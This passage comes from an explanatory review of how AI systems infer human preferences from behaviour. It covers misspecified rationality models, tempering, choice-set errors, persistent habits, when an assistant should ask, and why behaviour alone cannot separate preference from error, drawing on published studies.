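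The experiments support the optimistic reading. The researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity. They trained a program to imitate these players, then inferred where the imitator was trying to land. The inferred landing spot was more accurate when the assumed model of behavior was closer to the imitator's real behavior. Experiments with simulated people who were shortsighted or overestimated their control over chance events gave similar results.

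Hong and colleagues also prove that preference inference can fail badly when people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any record of behavior, they can construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The error can be arbitrarily large if rewards can be. In this construction, the person's behavior differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

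The optimistic theorem gives little reassurance about narrow models. This form of KL divergence heavily penalizes a model that gives low probabilities to things people do. It is 0.46 for the 70% and 97% example, and infinite if the model gives a probability of 0 to something people sometimes choose, in which case the theorem sets no limit on the error. A narrow model can also make c very small, which loosens the limit. If preferences can range from two units for B to two units for A, the theorem allows a squared error of up to 80 in the example, but the largest possible squared error is 16.

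The actual error is much smaller. After many choices, the narrow model fits best when the person prefers A by 0.24 units instead of 1. This estimate has the right direction and correctly predicts that they will choose A 70% of the time. Too high a β does less damage when the learner can conclude that a preference is weak. But the theorem covers only the best-fitting reward, not how sure the learner should be after three choices.

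### Fitting β and tempering the likelihood

The most direct remedy is to fit β to choices people make in pursuit of known goals. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) did this for a program that infers a person's cursor target, using 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. The paper then adjusted the program's confidence with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed at that level while keeping the probabilities in order. If guesses made with 97% confidence were right 70% of the time, the adjusted confidence would be about 70%.

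When nobody knows the goals, a modeler can estimate preferences and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this predicted new choices better than inferring preferences while assuming nearly perfect planning. The study's choosers were language models, so it doesn't show how well the approach works for people.

A language model has no β to adjust, but a modeler can temper its likelihood by raising it to a power below 1. In the running example, the right power is

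ln(0.70 / 0.30) / ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 0.847 / 3.476 = 0.244

Raising the odds of 32.3 to this power gives exactly 2.33, so after any number of choices the learner reaches the same conclusions as it would with the true model.

This works because the two preferences are mirror images. In the coffee example, though, the narrow model favors packaging over taste by 73 to 1. Tempering reduces this to 2.8 to 1 but still favors packaging, because raising two numbers to the same power never changes which is larger. To correct this, the modeler would have to raise the probability of every option available at each purchase to that power and rescale them to add up to 1, which requires the model's probabilities for the coffees the person didn't buy. This is the same as raising the temperature or lowering β, and it brings the probability of taste back to 0.67.

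The best power for one kind of choice may not be the best for another. *From Weights to Words* (2026) used language models' interpretations of people's choices to improve a statistical model of their preferences, for moral dilemmas (450 participants) and movies (449 participants). The researchers had to tune the weight given to those interpretations, and the best weight for moral dilemmas differed from the best weight for movies.

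### When the model's favored answer is wrong

Fitting and tempering change how strongly a choice counts as evidence, but not which preference it supports, so both fail when the model is wrong about what people with a given preference usually do.

For example, Peng and colleagues found that people tend to stay with a preselected energy plan, but their digital twins did not show this default effect. Suppose the standard plan is preselected, and only 30% of people who prefer the green plan switch to it, while 5% of those who prefer the standard plan switch by mistake. The model predicts that 97% of people in each group will choose the plan they prefer.

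If a researcher fits one power to equal numbers of both groups, the result reflects the average success rate, (30% + 95%) / 2 = 62.5%. The learner will then be 62.5% sure after any single choice. But the two choices are not equally informative:

| Choice | Conclusion | Confidence after tempering | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to green | Prefers green | 0.625 | 0.857 |
| Keeps standard | Prefers standard | 0.625 | 0.576 |

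Repeated choices make this worse. Someone who prefers green and faces the same form ten times will typically switch three times and keep the standard plan seven times. From those choices, the tempered model would give an 89% probability that they prefer the standard plan. A learner with the correct probabilities would give a 96% probability that they prefer green, because people who prefer the standard plan so rarely switch. More evidence will raise the probability the tempered model gives to the wrong answer, and no power above 0 can reverse this.

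In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β improved inferences about shortsighted people and people who attend mainly to the most intense moments, but not about people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. For that last bias, the best-fitting β varied a good deal between rewards, so a value measured on known goals did not carry over well to new ones. Even where fitting helped, a learner given an exact model of the bias often did much better.

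### What direct tests have found

A direct test would have a language model infer real people's preferences and give a confidence level for each inference, then check whether the inferences given 90% confidence match what those people want 90% of the time. Few such tests exist, and the closest ones use simulated people.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues had language models recommend flights to simulated users, each with a fixed preference over departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user liked best. The researchers compared its recommendations with those of an assistant that applied Bayes' rule exactly.

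Gemma 2 agreed with the assistant 84% of the time after training on the assistant's recommendations, and 69% of the time after training on the users' actual choices. The original model did little better than the 33% expected by chance. Both trained versions put more probability on a single flight than the assistant did. The version trained on the assistant's recommendations was better at being less decisive when the assistant was unsure (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30), which suggests that it helps to train on examples of well-judged uncertainty.

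But a model can make decisive recommendations without being overconfident. If a user is 60% likely to want a certain flight, recommending it every time is still the best policy. The simulated users also never made mistakes, except in test sets where the researchers replaced some choices with random ones, so these results provide little evidence about whether the models allow for human error.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, used a method like that of Jin and colleagues. A simulated person walks toward a Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed, and turns back to a Chinese one, passing up a Mexican one. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely these actions were under each of 20 possible preferences, then applied Bayes' rule. This gave a probability of 48.4% to the correct preference, Japanese first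 and Chinese second. When they asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, that preference got only 1.2%.

Across ten such routes, the method's conclusions correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal observer that assumes people move at random only 1% of the time. If real people wander or change their minds more often, the ideal observer is overconfident, and matching it is not evidence that the method is well calibrated. Gelpí and colleagues had no human data for the task, and the earlier experiment with candies and shocks showed that even agreement with human observers would not prove the conclusions right.

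In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether language models infer a preference from choices that do not show one. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In the prompt, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, 111 to 109 and 413 to 407. Someone who values the currencies equally would make the same choices, because each one gives them more money.

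The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount in one of the currencies. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people had chosen (d = 0.72, a fairly large effect). The effect was about as strong as in a companion study where people really had given up money for one currency. In every session, GPT-4o wrote that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

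The choices imply that a Tana is worth at most 413/407, or 1.015, Tenits, which rules out all but a tiny preference for Tanas. If a learner starts out giving equal probability to a clear preference for Tenits, a clear preference for Tanas and no preference, it should end up at about 50% for a clear preference for Tenits and 50% for no preference. GPT-4o instead treated a clear preference for Tenits as settled.

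The wording of the prompt weakens this result. In the prompt, people "tend to treat them differently" and "were found to prefer" one amount over another, so a careful human reader might also conclude that people like one currency better. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not run the test on people. They also measured mainly the models' own choices, so the study shows a mistaken inference but does not measure calibration.

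Newer models also give definite answers when the information does not support them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, lists of preferences and asked questions that the lists did not always settle. Accuracy was much lower on the unsettled questions, and close to zero in several settings. For example, knowing how someone ranks individual items often doesn't reveal which of two bundles they would prefer. All four models nearly always picked the bundle containing the single best item, even when it contained nothing else and the other bundle had 20 items.

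The models also sometimes erred toward uncertainty. When Hosseini and colleagues asked whether a chain of stated comparisons showed that someone preferred one item to another, GPT-5.2 often stopped searching too early and answered that the preference was unknown when the comparisons settled it. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro identify unsettled questions, but led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose it for settled ones too.

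*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) found a similar tendency when models wrote about users from only three facts. Even the model with the shortest answers had an over-inference rate, which measures how often claims went beyond those facts, of 45.1%. Both studies show that models often claim too much about people. But neither involved inferring preferences from observed choices, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from expecting people to behave too much alike.

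## How uncommon behavior is misread

Some people pursue a common goal in an unusual way. If a narrow model of human behavior gives their actions almost no probability under that goal, a learner that applies Bayes' rule will infer that they have an unusual goal. Watching them for longer can increase the probability the learner assigns to that wrong goal.

### Two goals and a side road

Suppose 90% of people want X and 10% want Y, and a side road, S, leads to both. 10% of the people who want X always take S, and 60% of the people who want Y always do. So 9% of the population want X and take S, and 6% want Y and take S. When someone takes S, the probability that they want X is 0.09/0.15 = 0.60. Seeing them take S again leaves it at 0.60, because everyone who takes S once takes it every time.

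A learner may know all these shares but treat each trip as an independent choice. After two trips by S it calculates

P(wants X | S, S) = (0.9 × 0.1²) / (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.6²) = 0.20

If the learner also believes that only 1% of the people who want X take S, the error is much larger. The table shows the probability that the person wants X.

| Trips by S | Correct | Right shares, independent trips | Only 1% of X-wanters take S, independent trips |
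|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |

The learner with the right shares correctly predicts that 15% of all trips go by S, so its spread ratio is 1. It still goes wrong because it treats a lasting habit as noise and counts every repetition as new evidence. Tempering the likelihood by a fixed power would only slow the decline.

After enough trips, this learner concludes that everyone who takes S wants Y and everyone else wants X. It is right about 87% of people (the 81% who want X and avoid S, and the 6% who want Y and take it). It would be right about 90% if it ignored the routes and assumed that everyone wants X. However long it observes them, the learner misreads every person who reaches X by the side road. If unusual habits are more common in some groups, it will misread people in those groups more often, much as digital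 twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes or less education.

A preference learner built on a language model can easily count each repetition of a habit as new evidence of what a person wants. The formula used by Jin and colleagues treats a person's actions as independent once their goal and belief are known. Putting the person's earlier actions in the prompt could help, but only if the model has learned how persistent habits are. Simulated users of the video app Kuaishou differed too little from one another relative to how much each one varied, which suggests that models underestimate this persistence.

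### Short-sighted people

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens when a learner assumes the wrong kind of mistake. They used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward for certain. Their starting point was the Bellman equation, which describes a perfect planner. It defines the value V of a situation s as

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

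Here, a is an action, s′ is a situation it may lead to, r is the immediate reward, and γ is the weight given to the future. Changing one part of the equation at a time produced eight kinds of irrationality. For example, lowering γ makes a person short-sighted, and distorting P makes them too optimistic.

The main tests used 20 small random worlds with 64 possible rewards. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its log loss, −log P(true reward | behavior), which is low when the learner assigns the true reward a high probability. They compared a learner given the correct model of the person's irrationality with one that always modeled the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The loss varied between irrationalities under the correct model, but using the wrong model raised it by far more than that variation. Inference with the wrong model could even be worse than keeping the prior, as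 in the side-road example.

Suppose a person in a grid world can go to a nearby reward worth 1 or a more distant one worth 4. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't take the distant reward into account and goes to the nearby one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. Leaving aside distance and the risk of accidents, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 would choose the nearby reward with probability 1/(1 + e³⁰), or about 1 in 10 trillion, so the learner would practically rule out the true values after a single trip.

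Unusual behavior can reveal more about preferences than perfect planning does, if the learner models that behavior correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible preferences. A learner that assigns equal probability to all four has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. After observing drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the learner's loss was still 1.383, because those drivers all merged into traffic in much the same way regardless of preference. For drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690. Those who cared most about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, so a learner that modeled their short planning horizon could infer their preference.

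A learner with an inexact model of the person's irrationality often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true when it knew the type of irrationality but not its strength, and when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another. However, Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 instead of fitting it to the person, so the Boltzmann learner's worse results may come partly from a poor choice of β. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β improved inferences about short-sighted people.

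### Options the person never considered

Like the observers who judged choices of candies and shocks, a learner needs correct information about which options the person had, and its information can easily be wrong.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice a cheaper, larger pack. A program that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

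With the β of 0.85 used earlier, a learner that starts with a 50% probability that the shopper prefers the flashy pack would raise it to 93% after three purchases. The probability should stay at 50%, because a shopper who sees only one pack buys it whichever pack they prefer.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids that contained lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, but the learner assumed a different set. The table gives the average regret, meaning the reward lost when the learner used the wrong set rather than the right one.

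| Who had the best route available | How the sets differed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Person and learner | Each contained routes missing from the other | −0.001 |
| Learner only | The learner's set contained all the person's routes and more | 0.228 |
| Learner only | Each contained routes missing from the other | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every case, so the high average in the last row comes from a few very bad outcomes among 24 trials. In one illustration of that case, the person could choose only between two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the learner's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

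Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this worst case less likely. That would not help the peanut buyer, because the learner's set is already too large. They also point out that the learner can easily detect its error when a person picks something outside the assumed set, but the peanut buyer never picks such an option.

The problem also occurs with real purchases of car insurance. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) reports that economists most often assume people choose from every feasible option or from a known subset. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (Barseghyan and Molinari, 2023) examines the choices of 7,736 American households. For collision damage, they could pick a deductible (the part of a loss they pay themselves) of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. About 13% picked $200, although at the prices offered,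 virtually no household that considered all five options should have. Households with little aversion to risk would do better with $250, and those with more aversion with $100.

A learner that assumed these households had compared all five options would have to infer a preference that neither standard theory in the study allows, or conclude that the households made mistakes. Barseghyan and Molinari instead explain the pattern by supposing that some households never considered the $100 or $250 option.

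### Inferring habits along with preferences

The most direct repair is to treat the population as a mixture of types and infer each person's type together with their preference. If k stands for a type, the probability that someone who wants X takes S twice is

P(S, S | X) = Σ P(k | X) × P(S | X, k)²

In the example, 10% of the people who want X always take S and the rest never do, so the probability that someone who wants X takes S on both trips is 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × 0² = 0.1. If the learner treats the trips as independent, it averages over types before squaring and gets 0.1² = 0.01. Squaring within each type before averaging restores the learner's answer to the correct 0.60.

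*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to planning. In its model, a person searches for a plan only up to a limited budget, acts on the partial plan and then searches again. In one puzzle, a player uses up a key to get closer to a blue gem without realizing that reaching it takes two more keys. The plan fails, but the method still infers that the player wanted the blue gem. But the model draws a new budget each time the player replans, so it treats short-sightedness more as noise than as a lasting trait.

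To use a mixture of types, an analyst must know each type's share of the population, which choices don't always reveal. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, studied when an analyst who knows only which options each type might choose can recover the shares from the population's choices. For almost all values of the unknown probabilities, this is possible exactly when each type can be matched to an option it sometimes chooses, with no two types matched to the same option. This requires at least as many options as types.

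The side-road example has four types of people (those who want X or Y, and who do or don't take S) but only two routes. Kops and colleagues show that watching people on several occasions can help. Here it would reveal that 15% always take S, but not how many of them want X, because people who take S behave the same whether they want X or Y. Finding that out would require observing another decision, one where people who want X choose differently from people who want Y.

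Mixtures also grow quickly with the number of options. In the insurance study, each household chose one of 30 combinations of two deductibles, so it could have considered any of 2³⁰ (more than a billion) sets of combinations. Barseghyan and Molinari described the mixture with about 30 numbers by assuming that households notice each combination independently of the others. They also relied on prices that differed more than tenfold between households. An assistant that has watched one person make a few choices has no comparable data, so it must take the mixture from data on other people.

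### A minimum probability for every action

An easier fix is to set a minimum probability for every action in the model. With a minimum of 5%, the learner that had assigned S a probability of 1% among people who want X would estimate the probability of X at 0.43 after one trip, instead of 0.13. But if the person repeats the action, the minimum only delays the error.

A better version applies to the person as a whole. Suppose the learner assumes that 5% of people follow an unexplained fixed habit, regardless of what they want. It also assumes that half of this group always takes S and the other half never does. It keeps its narrow beliefs about everyone else.

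| Trips by S | Correct | Floor of 5% on each trip | 5% of people with unexplained habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.00004 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.60 | Almost 0 | 0.88 |

As the trips continue, an unexplained habit becomes the most likely reason for them, and the learner's belief moves back toward its starting value of 0.90. That value is too high, but the learner no longer becomes certain of the wrong answer.

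Either floor makes the learner slower to recognize people whose goals really are unusual. If only 0.1% of the people who wanted X took S, one trip by S should lower the probability that the traveler wants X to 0.015. A floor of 5% would leave it at 0.43.

Economists sometimes add a "trembling hand" to a model, so that people occasionally pick an option by accident. This fits the insurance data poorly. If accidents were spread evenly over the five deductibles, 65% of households would have to choose by accident for 13% to have a $200 deductible. At least 13% would then also have a $100 deductible, but only about 1% did. Barseghyan and Molinari note that noise of this kind often fails to reconcile models with what people choose. A floor on the probability of each action keeps the learner from ruling out the truth, but it doesn't show which unusual actions are common.

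### When a confident learner stops asking

Asking people what they want avoids much of this guesswork, but an assistant that chooses its own questions has to decide when to ask. It is worth asking if

chance of being wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

After two trips by S, the learner whose model has only 1% of X-wanters taking S infers Y and estimates a 0.25% chance of being wrong, when the actual chance is 60%. This learner will ask only if a mistake is more than 400 times as bad as asking. A learner with the correct model would lean toward X, with a 40% chance of being wrong, and would ask whenever a mistake was more than 2.5 times as bad as asking.

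The learner with the right shares does little better. If it stops asking once it is 95% sure, it stops after the third trip, when it gives Y a probability of 0.96. After that, it gets no answers that could contradict its conclusion, which every further trip by S seems to confirm. Its records would show confident inferences and no sign of a problem. These results come from working through the example, not from an experiment.

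One safeguard is to question some people at random, including those whose preferences the assistant has inferred with high confidence. Asking three people who keep taking S would turn up at least one who wants X 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). An assistant that expected such an answer once in 400 cases would then have good reason to doubt its model. The drawback is that it must also bother people it has understood correctly.

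The assistant's choice of question also matters. Freedman and colleagues propose that when a choice looks unrealistic, a robot should check with the person whether it has assumed the right options. Asking "Did you see the cheaper pack?" could show that a purchase is not evidence of taste. Answers about values are less dependable. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

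### Hidden differences in pooled answers

Developers often collect comparisons from many people and fit a single set of preferences to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input. Examples include who gave the answer and errors in that person's judgment.

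One example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Suppose reading about it makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10 units each. The average effect is −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so a standard preference model learns to omit it.

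Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others. The Borda count reflects how many people prefer an option but not how much it matters to them. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average effect would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave the grant out. The comparisons would still be identical, so no method can distinguish the two cases using only the comparisons.

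When the variation is the same kind of noise for every option, the standard method usually ranks options by their average value. It can fail to do so when the variation comes from lasting differences between people. As with the earlier 70/30 split, one answer per person doesn't show which kind of variation is present.

Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of values for each option. They tested this on a dataset in which people had compared chatbot replies. Half the comparisons were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the model wasn't told which were which. The replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in value in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. From this drop, one could correctly infer that the model was missing something, but not identify what it was missing.

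The ranges also make it possible to judge replies more cautiously. A standard model trained on the combined data rated a harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With one version of the method, judging each reply by the low end of its range cut this to 13.4%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Why behavior cannot separate preference from error

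Even a complete record of what someone does in every situation would not be enough to determine what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's preferences into behavior, including the person's biases. For any behavior and any preference, some planner connects the two, such as one that produces that behavior whatever the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior fails to identify their preferences. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the preferences and the planner that turns them into actions. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior. "This person values doing exactly what they do, and never errs" adds almost nothing to that information, so it is among the shortest. A realistic explanation is longer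 because it also has to describe human error, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a preference from its opposite, because reversing both the preference and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds only a few instructions to the program. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are long has been argued for but not proved. The ambiguity doesn't depend on program length, though, since a learner that already knows all the behavior can't resolve it by watching more.

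The learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they tend to err. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A language model may have learned such assumptions, including mistaken ones, from human writing.

Other kinds of data can narrow the possible explanations for a choice. Lowering the collision deductible from $500 to $250 cost households $56 on average, which pays off on average only if the chance of a claim is above 22%. The average estimated chance was 8.1%, yet about a quarter of households chose $250 or less. Those households may strongly dislike risk, give small probabilities too much weight, or think accidents are more common than they are. Barseghyan and Molinari acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish distorted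 weights from mistaken beliefs. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a similar problem, in which researchers who don't know which options people considered must either restrict the model or collect richer data. For insurance, that data could include how likely each household thinks an accident is. A household that pays the $56 because it wrongly expects an accident every four years may want only better information, while one that pays it knowing the odds may want the cover.
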